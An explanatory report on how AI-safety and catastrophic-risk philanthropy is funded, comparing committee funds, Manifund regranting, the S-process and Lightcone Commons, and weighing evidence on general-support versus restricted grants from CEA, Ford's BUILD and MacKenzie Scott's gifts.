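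The fund closed in August 2026. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many other funders now support AI safety. Parikh also found that the grants he was most excited about were often the ones that worried CEA most, such as payments to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy advocacy. He had begun to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought this tradeoff was reasonable for CEA but did not want to make it himself.

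The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform described below. The rest will seed the Transformative AI Fund, which Lundin runs and which starts with about $1 million. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. The fund will not support biosecurity or nuclear projects unless they also involve AI, so small pandemic projects that don't involve AI have one fewer place to apply.

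Parikh and CEA disagree about who should make small grants. The old fund relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, because Parikh thinks full-time grant-making is a poor way to develop deep views about AI. CEA wants full-time staff, and Robinson and Howie cite its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised $9.9 million in 2025 under a full-time chair, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. This is good evidence that full-time leadership helps with fundraising, but not that full-time staff choose better projects. Full-time leadership should also help with unanswered emails.

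The Infrastructure Fund still has no full-time chair. Early in 2026 Robinson and Howie described it as in "maintenance mode" until they could hire one, and in August EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* entry still listed it among EA Funds' four funds. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. This affects Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give a tenth of their income. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the charity had relied on this fund and another that is also closing to allocate donations for catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements, but only one, a nuclear policy fund, was ready to be assessed.

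### Regranting by individuals

Manifund, an online funding platform, gives chosen experts, called regrantors, a budget for grants to make at their own discretion. Each applicant posts a public page explaining what they would do with the money. Any regrantor can then offer a sum, usually with a comment explaining why. Manifund's staff approve the grant and send the money, without requiring a committee's agreement.

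Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total and an average of about $15,000 each. In the 15 months to June 2026, regrantors gave away $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. The smaller grants included $500 for emergency travel to an EA Global conference and a total of $10,000 for a musical about AI safety. But eight projects received over half of the money. The largest sum, $365,000 from five regrantors, went to Forethought, which studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI.

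A regrantor can know things about an organisation's work that a distant funder may not, as the Forethought grants show. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000. Ethan Perez gave $100,000, saying that Forethought's work had strongly influenced his own safety research and opened up areas he hadn't considered. His testimony is useful because he uses the research, but regrantors are also likely to favour work that resembles their own.

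Regrantors risk adverse selection, in which they attract projects that better-informed funders have already rejected. When Nanda gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI, he argued that it lacked funding only because no existing funder covered that kind of work. Regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure likewise noted that it struggled to get money from the usual sources. A project may have this difficulty because it is unusual, because it is bad, or because the people running it have fallen out with somebody important, and a regrantor working alone has to judge which.

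When 22 people can each act alone, a project needs only one supporter among them. This helps good ideas that a committee would find too odd, but it also means that the most optimistic person decides whether a project goes ahead. The FTX Future Fund handed out budgets in a similar way in 2022. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, published in November 2026, Nathan Young worried that the "freewheeling" regranting of that year might be returning. Young wanted somewhere to report concerns about people in the field, but didn't know how to create it without making everyone afraid to speak or act.

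### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses a procedure called the S-process, which combines the judgements of several "recommenders" without requiring them to agree.

Applicants first apply for a speculation grant from someone with a small budget they can give out immediately. Receiving one normally gets them into the main round. A recommender can also admit an application without one, but must then evaluate it. Recommenders skim every application in the round and investigate some closely. For each project they evaluate, they write notes and draw a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do after the project has received a given amount. Most curves slope downwards, because the first $50,000 may pay for a founder's salary and the tenth $50,000 for a nicer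 office.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes the next step from experience, having been a recommender four times. The participants take turns to give money to whichever remaining option they value most. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each and allot it in steps of $50,000. They value three projects as follows:

| Next $50,000 | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
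|---|---|---|
| Course, first $50,000 | 10 | 9 |
| Course, second $50,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Forum, first $50,000 | 6 | 0 |
| Forum, second $50,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory, first $50,000 | 0 | 8 |
| Laboratory, second $50,000 | 0 | 5 |

Ana goes first and funds the course. Ben would have done the same, but he now values another $50,000 for the course at only 2, so he funds the laboratory, which he values at 8. Ana then funds the forum, which she values at 6, and Ben gives his last $50,000 to the laboratory, where he values it at 5. If they had chosen without seeing each other's grants, both would have funded the course, and it would have received $50,000 that neither thought it could use well.

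Ben has done better than Ana because she paid for the course they both wanted. If he had gone first, he would have paid for it and she could have given the forum twice as much. Donating in smaller steps removes most of the advantage of going second. If they took turns giving $1,000 at a time, each would pay $25,000 for the course and have $75,000 left for a favourite project.

The calculation is quick, but it relies on judgements that take people a great deal of time. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications after the first filter. The fund expected recommenders to spend 30 hours, an average of about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the volume, although more money and better projects were available than before.

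### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to open the S-process to more donors. Lightcone had helped build the software through which SFF and an earlier scheme, Lightspeed Grants, distributed over $100 million. Habryka expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders together matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is advised by Coefficient Giving, planned to give about $5 million.

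Applicants answer four questions about their work, what they would do with the money, who is involved and the practical details. Lightcone's staff give each application an initial rating of one to five stars. Evaluators then set a "funding order": starting with the best project, they decide how much they would give each one before moving on to the next. Unlike SFF's recommenders, they can ignore applications outside their expertise and needn't attend meetings. They can also recommend projects that never applied.

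Funders can rank projects themselves, rank evaluators and let them choose, or do both. They see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money. If one funder changes a budget or a ranking, the software recalculates everyone's grants and the others can respond. Every funder then approves a final list and promises to pay within two months. Lightcone bars funders who break this promise from future rounds.

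When several funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving $6 million in total and another $2 million, and both think a project should get $400,000. The first pays three-quarters, or $300,000, and the second pays $100,000. If the second thinks the project should get only $200,000, they split that amount into $150,000 and $50,000, and the first pays the other $200,000 alone, for a total of $350,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second.

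Funders also pay a 5 per cent fee on top of each grant. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* divides this into 3 per cent for the platform and 2 per cent for evaluators. On the $400,000 project the fee is $20,000, of which the larger funder pays $15,000, although Lightcone offers discounts to large donors. Evaluators earn a share of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to win funders' trust, but they lose income if they advise a funder to give less or wait a year.

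### Speed, cost and unusual projects

The table compares the four mechanisms as they worked in 2026, or, for committee funds, in the years before.

| | Committee fund | Manifund regranting | SFF's S-process | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Open all year, with some waits of months | As fast as one regrantor decides | Applicants wait for a round, apart from speculation grants | Two months after the first deadline, with some faster direct grants |
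| Cost of deciding | Managers' time and the host charity's legal checks | One person's time | 30 hours or more per recommender | 5% fee, plus the funder's own time |
| Small or unusual projects | Welcome if the host accepts the legal risk | Need one enthusiast | Usually need a speculation grant first | Need one willing evaluator or funder, and nobody has a veto |
| Reason for a donor to wait | Others may fill the pot | Another regrantor may pay | Weak, because recommenders share costs | Weak, unless a funder hides an interest |

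Lundin notes that applicants who can't get money in time may take a doctorate or a safer job instead. The worst documented case among these mechanisms is probably from the Long-Term Future Fund. In the comments on the fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), someone who had applied at the end of April reported sending two emails over four months and getting no reply. A fund manager apologised for missing them. One complaint can't show how long most applicants waited. Lundin has declined to promise a response time for the new fund until his team can meet it, but he has promised to publish actual response times in a quarterly report.

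Small rounds can be fast. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 round with three named reviewers, set a deadline of 13 July and promised final decisions by 28 July. The first Lightcone Commons round closed to applicants on 23 August, with recommendations due around 23 October and payment about a month later. When a commenter calculated that later applicants might wait two to five months, Habryka replied that only the first round had a fixed closing date. He expected waits to average about two months after that, and two or three weeks if he could move to monthly rounds in 2027.

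Lightcone Commons also lets a funder give a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately, so that projects need not wait for the next round. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project is also funded in that round, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget. The grantor can therefore risk funding someone who needs rent this month, and loses the money only if the project isn't funded in the round. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get part of their money this way within one or two weeks.

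Donors put in time as well as paying the fee. Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours if they bring a trusted evaluator, about ten if they have to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about fifty if they pick projects themselves. New evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each round. Someone who directs $1 million would earn $20,000, which is decent pay for 70 hours, but someone who directs $50,000 would earn $1,000 for the same work, so specialists in small projects are subsidising the donors.

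Grant applications also take up applicants' time. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone Infrastructure suggested spending one to two hours on an application and offered sessions to keep people from overthinking it. A short form helps a student with an unusual idea much more than an institute with a fundraising department. It also gives evaluators more work, because they have to find out what the applicant left out.

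### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about an applicant are often former colleagues, mentors or friends, and so have conflicts of interest. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), about a grant programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons why some good ideas were not funded. Turning down such applications protects the programme's reputation but disadvantages applicants because of whom they know. On Manifund, disclosure is more common. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone Infrastructure $50,000, she disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Readers can then discount her opinion, but only after the grant has been made.

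Conflicts of interest are particularly hard to avoid at Lightcone Commons. Habryka runs the platform and evaluates projects on it. He also helped to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which is sending much of its remaining money to the platform. Lightcone waived its 5 per cent fee on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The waiver was right, but the choice of grantees matters far more than the fee, and the fund's former managers may well know many of the applicants. The other evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. The institute itself relies on donations.

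Habryka's launch announcement doesn't restrict which organisations an evaluator may recommend. The main safeguard is that funders and rival evaluators can usually read the reasoning and object. This could work well for a funder who spends ten hours reading the arguments, but it will do little for one who spends two. A simple rule barring evaluators from directing money to their own employers would have almost no downside, since other evaluators could still recommend those organisations.

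Some people work for several intermediaries. Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch are Manifund regrantors, and all three reviewed the grantmaking.ai round. Parikh headed the Long-Term Future Fund, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and is an evaluator on Lightcone Commons, to which both funds contribute. An applicant rejected by one funder may be assessed by the same person at the next, so there are fewer independent opinions than funds.

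### Waiting for others to pay

Investors want to back a good company early because they get a larger share for their money, but donors have an incentive to wait. If two foundations like the same project, the one that waits may find that the other has paid for it, and can then spend its own money on something only it cares about. If both wait, the project may run out of money even though both wanted it to survive.

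Proportional splitting removes the advantage of going last within a round, since the software works out the shares only after everyone has stated their wishes, but a funder can still gain by hiding its wishes. In the earlier example, the $2 million funder could leave the project off its list and save $100,000 plus the fee. The project would lose nothing, because the $6 million funder would pay the full $400,000. Mowshowitz acknowledges that people can game the system but argues that they can't do it without being obvious. That is plausible among a dozen funders who know each other's tastes and read the same evaluations, but gaming would be much harder to notice among hundreds of strangers.

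Splitting also slightly weakens the incentive to give more. If the $2 million funder raises its giving to $6 million, its share of the project doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, and the other funder gets $100,000 back to spend elsewhere. A donor who dislikes the other funder's remaining choices might prefer to give the extra money privately. Tallinn's offer for the first round strengthened the incentive to give, because donors who held back risked losing his $10 million as well. Other funders tentatively pledged about $14 million, enough to meet his condition.

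The other mechanisms offer weaker protection against funders waiting for others to give. A Manifund regrantor can see what others have offered and hope that they cover the rest, though few can have waited long, because regrantors spent about 95 per cent of their budget in the latest cycle. A donor to a committee fund can wait for richer donors to fill it. Open Philanthropy's matching offer made waiting more expensive, since each dollar a small donor withheld could cost the fund three.

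### Acceptance rates and results

Open calls reject most applicants. ACX Grants funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, or 6 per cent. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports 12 grants from nearly 500 applications, or between 2 and 3 per cent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose 60 alignment research projects from more than 800 applications. It asked only 101 applicants for a full proposal, which saved the rest the work of writing one.

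These acceptance rates are a poor measure of how much good work goes unfunded. A four-question form will attract more weak applications than a forty-page one, so its acceptance rate will be lower even if the same projects win. Statements about what funders would do with more money are more useful. Mowshowitz would have been happy for his SFF choices to receive vastly more than the 2026 round could give, and the Long-Term Future Fund's frozen grants in 2023 had already passed the fund's own test.

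Evidence on what the grants achieved is thinner. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of career transitions and independent research, or $100,000 per person-year, but this doesn't show what the recipients produced. The fund can cite successes such as its early grant to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. When Asya Bergal stepped down as its chair, she acknowledged in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into how it operated.

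Lundin expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. If that is right, neither a year of ordinary results nor one famous success would show much about how well a grantmaker chooses. Lightcone Commons could eventually provide a better test, because its evaluators rank the projects that don't receive grants as well as those that do, and can publish their rankings. The first round's grants were settled only this autumn, but in two or three years somebody could check which evaluators had ranked the successful projects highly, including projects that were funded elsewhere.

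## General support and how it works

General support is a grant that an organisation may spend on any part of its charitable work, including rent, salaries and projects nobody had thought of when the donor paid. A restricted grant gives the funder more control because it can be spent only on a named project or purpose, such as a summer school on biosecurity. If the school costs less than expected, the charity can't use the difference to pay its accountant unless the donor agrees.

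A charity may spend even unrestricted money only on the purposes in its governing document, though these can be very broad. According to EV UK's *Trustees' Report* (2025), the British half of Effective Ventures may pursue any purpose that its trustees choose and that English law counts as charitable. Its trustees could therefore move unrestricted money from career advice to malaria work, but could not give it to a political party.

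### Length, conditions and endings

A multi-year grant commits money for more than one year, with or without restrictions on how it is spent. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* records an unrestricted grant of $5,222,653 over three years to Founders Pledge, a London charity that asks technology entrepreneurs to pledge part of their proceeds when they sell their companies. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, received an unrestricted grant of £2,410,953 over five years in annual instalments, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*.

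An unrestricted grant can also be short. Good Ventures' *WaitList Zero — General Support (January 2018)* records $100,000 to support an American policy group for about 18 months. A restricted grant could last longer, such as five years of funding for a single fellowship. The fellowship's director could sign a lease and hire permanent staff, but couldn't lend the money to the rest of the charity when it was short of cash.

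In a conditional grant, the donor pays some or all of the money only if something happens first, such as the charity raising an equal sum elsewhere. The charity may then be free to spend the money as it likes.

An endowment is a sum that a charity invests, normally spending only the returns. If a charity can safely spend 4 per cent a year, a $10 million endowment gives it $400,000 a year indefinitely. The same $10 million given as general support over ten years would provide $1 million a year and then run out. An endowment protects a charity if its donors change their minds, but it is a poor choice for a donor who expects the decisive years for AI to come soon, because most of the money would stay invested during those years.

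An exit grant is a funder's final grant to an organisation, and gives it time to find other donors or close in an orderly way. Lightcone Infrastructure received one in 2023. An exit grant can also be short-term general support, as WaitList Zero's $100,000 grant was.

### The life of a grant to CEA

Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) $2.5 million in March 2017 and published its reasoning in *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)*, so the grant illustrates most of the stages of a general-support grant.

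Open Philanthropy thought that CEA's leaders broadly shared its aims and that CEA had achieved a lot for the money. CEA had spent less than $5 million in its history, so the new grant equalled at least half of its total past spending. Giving What We Can, then a CEA project, had collected pledges worth about $1.4 billion. Open Philanthropy guessed that these would eventually produce at least $150 million in donations that people would not have made otherwise, about a tenth of the amount pledged.

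Open Philanthropy also listed doubts about the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its staff thought CEA's conferences in 2015 and 2016 had sometimes put prestige ahead of intellectual content and its marketing had been too aggressive, and they were unsure that its research was worth much. The grant still funded CEA as a whole. CEA disclosed in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, was also one of its trustees. A trustee knows a charity far better than an outsider does, but Beckstead was also judging managers he helped to oversee.

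Open Philanthropy gave general support to leaders it trusted as a deliberate policy. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), adapted from its internal guidance for programme officers, advises officers to find people who share the funder's main goals and let those people work out the details, since grantees usually know their work better than the funder does. If the right person works inside a larger organisation, the funder may make the money conditional on that person staying in charge.

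The next step is to settle the budget. Many applicants try to guess what a funder will accept and ask for too little, so Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes ask what they would do with twice as much. CEA planned to hire staff, raise salaries that Open Philanthropy considered low, and spend more on local groups and conferences. The funder worked out the effect on the assumption that it would give another $2.5 million a year later:

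| Effect of $5 million over two years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Higher spending in 2017 | $1.25 million |
| Higher spending in 2018 | $1.875 million |
| Less money raised from other donors, and larger reserves for 2019 | $1.875 million |

More than a third of the money would therefore not have raised CEA's spending in those two years. Part of it would have gone into reserves. A charity that spends $200,000 a month and has $1.2 million in reserve can survive for six months without income. Restricted grants rarely help build reserves. Coefficient Giving, for example, tells restricted grantees in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* to return unused money or ask for more time.

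Open Philanthropy also wanted to supply less than half of CEA's budget. Such a limit gives a charity a strong reason to find other donors, since it must raise at least as much from them as it takes from the main funder. It also works as an unstated matching condition. If CEA had already been at the limit and other donors had given $100,000 less, CEA could have lost another $100,000 from Open Philanthropy.

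Coefficient Giving typically recommends grants for another body to pay, such as the Good Ventures foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor suggests gifts). Payment then depends mostly on legal checks. An established American charity needs little more than proof of its status, while checks on a foreign one commonly take 45 to 90 days. More than 99 per cent of recommended grants have gone through. The choice of payer can matter to an American charity, which may have to prove to the tax authorities that it has public support. Money from Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds counts as such support, but money from Good Ventures does not.

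Grantees have little reporting to do. Programme officers mostly follow a grant's progress by phone or by asking for particular information. One of the outside bodies that pay the grants sometimes requires an annual report for legal reasons, but Coefficient Giving advises grantees to spend as little time as possible on it, because it doesn't use these reports to decide on renewals.

For the 2017 grant, Beckstead wrote down predictions that the funder could check later. He gave a 71 per cent chance that Giving What We Can would have between 3,500 and 5,000 members at the start of 2018. He also gave a 30 per cent chance that CEA would show by November that its EAGx conferences produced new pledges for less than $2,000 each. Predictions like these let a funder judge results without telling a charity how to spend its money. By 2019 Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing them, although its staff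 still used them in renewal decisions.

Open Philanthropy had planned to renew the grant for between $1.25 million and $2.5 million. In June 2018 it gave £2 million ($2,688,000), slightly more than the top of that range. The table below shows every grant to CEA that Open Philanthropy listed as general support from 2017 to May 2024, including these first two.

| Grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
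| 2017 | $2,500,000 | General support |
| 2018 | $2,688,000 | General support |
| 2019 | $2,756,250 | General support |
| 2019 | $1,755,921 | General support and community-building grants |
| 2020 | $4,146,795 | General support and community-building grants |
| 2021 | $7,500,000 | General support |
| 2022 | $26,000,000 | General support |
| January 2023 | $4,700,000 | General support |
| June 2023 | $11,000,000 | General support |
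| May 2024 | $23,153,562 | General support |

The general support grants total $86.2 million, but they cover periods of different lengths, so they don't show CEA's yearly income. Over the same years, Open Philanthropy gave CEA another $21.6 million for specific purposes, including two shared offices and a book. Open Philanthropy therefore funded CEA mainly through general support and used restricted grants for additional projects.

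From 2019, a committee of staff and outside advisers set the size of Open Philanthropy's largest grants to effective altruism organisations. Members read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the proposals. It explained in *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* that it had struggled to understand each grantee well enough to provide "sufficient oversight and accountability", given how much of their money it supplied. It added that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations went deeper than they did. In February 2022 it replaced the committee with two grant-making teams, and it made its largest grant to CEA that year.

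### The cost of running the office

Charities want general support partly because projects share costs that no single project can claim. Rent, insurance, accounting, fundraising and the director's salary all serve several programmes at once. Suppose a charity spends $1.5 million a year on its programmes and $500,000 on shared costs. Every grant it receives is restricted, and each allows an extra 10 per cent for shared costs:

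missing money = $500,000 − (10% × $1,500,000) = $350,000

The donors have paid for every programme in full, but the charity still can't pay its rent. It would need an allowance of 33 per cent to break even.

Growth makes this worse. If the charity wins another $300,000 project and its shared costs grow in proportion, they rise by $100,000, but the new grant covers only $30,000 of the increase. The gap widens to $420,000, so a charity can run out of money even if it wins every restricted grant it applies for.

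Coefficient Giving's limits are close to the one in the example. It allows universities at most 10 per cent of direct costs and typically allows other organisations 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the charity would be short by $275,000.

A general-support grant of $350,000 would close the original gap. The charity could also charge some shared costs to its projects, if the donors allow it. If $200,000 of the spending on rent and the director's time supports particular programmes, programme costs rise to $1.7 million and shared costs fall to $300,000. The allowance then brings in $170,000, leaving a gap of $130,000.

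Donors impose these limits to avoid paying for an oversized head office. That is a fair worry, but a fixed percentage is a crude safeguard, because a small charity that has just hired its first accountant may look more wasteful than a large one with three unnecessary managers.

### When a restriction changes nothing

A restriction applies only to the donor's money, not to money the charity already had. Suppose a charity has $1 million of unrestricted income and plans to spend $400,000 on a conference and $600,000 on everything else. A donor who favours conferences then gives it a restricted grant.

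| | No grant | $400,000 for the conference | $600,000 for the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the conference | $400,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Spending on everything else | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

With the $400,000 grant, the charity can spend the donor's money on the conference and move its own $400,000 from the conference to a podcast. This complies with the restriction, but the donor has in effect funded the podcast. With the $600,000 grant, the charity still has only $400,000 of its own money to move, so spending on the conference must rise by at least $200,000.

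Funders call this problem fungibility. Michael Levine suggests asking why the applicant can't do the project with money it already has. If it has very little money, he writes, perhaps the funder should give unrestricted support. If it has money but prefers to spend it on something else, the funder should find out whether it has a good reason and whether it would do the project well.

Open Philanthropy could have barred CEA from spending the 2017 grant on research, the part of CEA's work it doubted. That would have achieved little, because CEA expected to get more than half of its money from other donors and could have spent that money on research instead. Restricting the use of funds made more difference when Open Philanthropy later gave CEA $8,875,000 for a shared office in Harvard Square. This was more than CEA's entire general-support grant for 2021, so CEA could hardly have planned to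 pay for the office anyway.

A grant can free up other donors' money as well as the charity's own. If a foundation fills a charity's budget, the charity's other supporters may give elsewhere. Open Philanthropy worried less about this with CEA because it expected CEA's other supporters to share its aims and spend the money on something it would also value.

### Conditions without restrictions

Restrictions govern what money may pay for, and conditions govern whether it arrives. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution, a non-profit that does research on AI alignment and was formerly called Sequent, makes the difference easy to see. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the total into $108 million that is certain and $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". ("Compute" means processing power.)

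Resolution should still get the $108 million if it hires nobody, though it would struggle to spend it. If it recruits well and needs the computers, it can receive up to $160 million. These conditions don't restrict what it can spend the money on. Resolution plans to use the grant for research and to pass a small part of it on to other researchers and shared services, but unless the grant agreement requires this, it could spend the money on something else, such as a conference.

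The condition suits a new organisation whose needs nobody can predict. Coefficient Giving can use the $52 million elsewhere if Resolution grows slowly, while Resolution can tell candidates that there is money for a larger team. But a director who needs a few more hires to release millions of dollars has a reason to lower the hiring standard. How serious this is depends on how the two organisations measure "hiring success".

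The $108 million that Resolution is certain to receive is about as much as all the grants to CEA on Open Philanthropy's list from 2017 to 2024, and the funding was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, although Resolution wants to raise money from several sources once it has results. A charity with ten donors can usually work around one donor's restriction by moving other money, but Resolution has no other large grant to move, so any restriction in the agreement would be hard to work around.

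### Evidence from the Ford Foundation

The best evidence on general support comes from outside catastrophic-risk work. The Ford Foundation began its Building Institutions and Networks Initiative, or BUILD, in 2016. The programme gave social justice organisations about five years of flexible money and help to strengthen their management, finances and governance. The foundation's *What we've built with BUILD* puts the programme's size at $1 billion.

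Ford commissioned the Swedish consultancy NIRAS to evaluate BUILD, first between 2018 and 2022 and then over a longer period. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) covers 289 grantees with annual budgets from $200,000 to nearly $240 million. The evaluators collected 110 survey responses, interviewed 27 organisations, and held four focus groups and regular discussions with a panel of 15 grantees. In all, 160 grantees contributed. The evaluators also checked reports, accounts and outside sources.

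Eighty-three per cent of grantees said BUILD had contributed "to a large extent" to their ability to achieve their mission, and 94 per cent said clearer strategy had been instrumental in this. Grantees that relied on BUILD for more than 30 per cent of their budget reported a larger contribution than others did.

These figures show that grantees valued the programme, but they don't measure how much more the grantees achieved because of it. The evaluation had no comparison group of similar organisations without BUILD money. Some grantees also had long, unrestricted grants from other funders, and the evaluators couldn't separate the effects. BUILD combined flexible money with help to strengthen the organisation, so even a perfect measurement of the programme's effect would not isolate the effect of general support. Some grantees were also still waiting to hear about a second grant, which may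 have made them reluctant to criticise the funder.

In the one comparison included in the earlier evaluation, BUILD grantees gave Ford higher scores than its other grantees did for understanding their strategy and goals, according to Philea (2023), an association of European foundations. More than two-thirds of respondents also described a more trusting relationship with their programme officer. This suggests that a funder can stop controlling projects without losing touch with its grantees, though it doesn't show that the grantees achieved more.

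The evaluation's most persuasive finding is that grantees couldn't plan properly because they didn't know whether more money would follow. The number who reported this problem rose over the years. Organisations that received no second BUILD grant struggled to maintain the improvements they had made with the first. Ford has since discontinued BUILD, although it says it will include flexible support in most of its grants, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't*. General support had already grown from a third of Ford's grant budget in 2015 to 80 per cent in 2022.

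### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from her share in Amazon, attaches almost no conditions to her gifts. In five years she gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations and let them decide what to spend it on and when. Many had never applied and learned of the gift only when it came. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research organisation, studied the results for three years. It had received $10 million from Scott, but paid for the research with other donors' money.

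In the first year the center approached more than 700 recipients and heard from 277 of them. Fortune (2022) reported that nearly 90 per cent called the gift their largest unrestricted donation, and 98 per cent were putting money into new or existing programmes. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports the final survey, which 813 organisations answered, a response rate of 43 per cent. The median gift was $5 million, or 77 per cent of the recipient's budget for the previous year. The median grant from the larger foundations in the center's records is $123,000 by comparison.

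Recipients reported more impact, stronger finances and less exhausted leaders. The researchers found little sign that small charities mismanaged such large gifts or that other donors withdrew, both of which many foundations had feared. Another fear is a "funding cliff", in which a charity expands on a single gift and then can't pay for what it has built. The survey reached charities only one to four years after their gifts, when many may still have had money left. The researchers cautioned that the full effects could take decades to understand (Fortune, 2025).

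The study went further than Ford's by comparing recipients' tax filings with those of more than 1,500 similar charities that had received nothing from Scott. The researchers matched the two groups on budget, field and sources of income. But Scott's advisers had chosen charities with stable finances, experienced leaders and evidence of results. The matching doesn't capture most of those qualities, so the recipients might have done better than the others even without the gift. Part of the financial improvement is also the gift itself, because a charity that receives $5 million and spends it over several years will look richer in the meantime.

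Non-response is another problem. Larger charities answered slightly less often than smaller ones. The most serious bias would arise if charities that had struggled with the gift were less likely to reply, and the researchers couldn't check whether this happened.

### What carries over to young organisations

A typical recipient of Scott's money had 50 staff, a budget of $7 million and other donors. Many organisations in catastrophic-risk work have a handful of staff, a short track record and one main funder. They may have no finance manager, and their founders may never have managed anyone. The finding that charities coped well with Scott's large gifts is therefore weak evidence that these organisations would too, particularly as Scott's advisers had looked for charities that were likely to cope.

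The evidence on flexibility probably applies better to young organisations, since they change their plans more often than old ones and should benefit more from the freedom to do so. BUILD's grantees also included some small organisations, and those that depended heavily on it reported the largest benefits. But they also had the most reason to speak well of it, out of gratitude or tact.

The harm from uncertainty about renewal carries over most clearly. A charity with five donors can lose one and shrink, but a charity that gets 80 per cent of its $2 million budget from one donor has to find $1.6 million or dismiss most of its staff if that donor leaves. Until it knows the donor's decision, it can't sensibly sign a three-year lease.

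### Freedom, control and the end of a grant

The best argument for general support is that organisations learn things during the work that nobody knew when the proposal was written. An organisation that teaches AI safety may find halfway through the year that a new model has made its exercises useless, or that its graduates need help finding jobs more than they need another course. With general support, it can change its plans immediately. Under a restricted grant from Coefficient Giving, it has to ask its programme officer about a significant change and may need a formal amendment. If the officer replies within a week, the restriction causes little delay, so general support helps most when the funder is slow, distant or stubborn.

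Critics worry that general support makes failure easy to hide. A charity with one excellent programme and two poor ones can keep all three going, and a funder that relies on telephone calls may hear mostly about the excellent one. This can happen even to a funder with professional staff, as Open Philanthropy showed when it admitted that it lacked enough oversight of its large effective altruism grantees. Restricting grants helps less than it seems to. A donor can confirm that a conference took place but not that it was worth holding, and the charity may have shifted its own money to something the donor never examined. It would be better to agree in advance on what the organisation should achieve, as Open Philanthropy did with its 2017 predictions, and then publish the results.

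General support may also pay for work that the donor dislikes. This can be deliberate. Ford, for example, doesn't lobby or earmark grants for lobbying, but its grantees may use general support to lobby within the law. If a donor objects to a fifth of what a charity does, a fifth of any grant will go to that work only if the charity spends new money in the same proportions as old money. The donor should ask what the charity would add with another $1 million, or cut if it had $1 million less. If the answer is the work the donor objects to, a restriction will often fail for the reasons given above, and the donor would do better to support another charity.

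The shock of losing funding when a grant ends is harder to avoid. Levine thinks a commitment of two or three years is often enough for a small organisation to plan, because the organisation can change so much in that time. Open Philanthropy committed five years of funding to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington, which had to recruit experts before it could produce anything. A longer commitment delays the shock and makes recruitment easier, but the donor has to keep paying even if the organisation disappoints.

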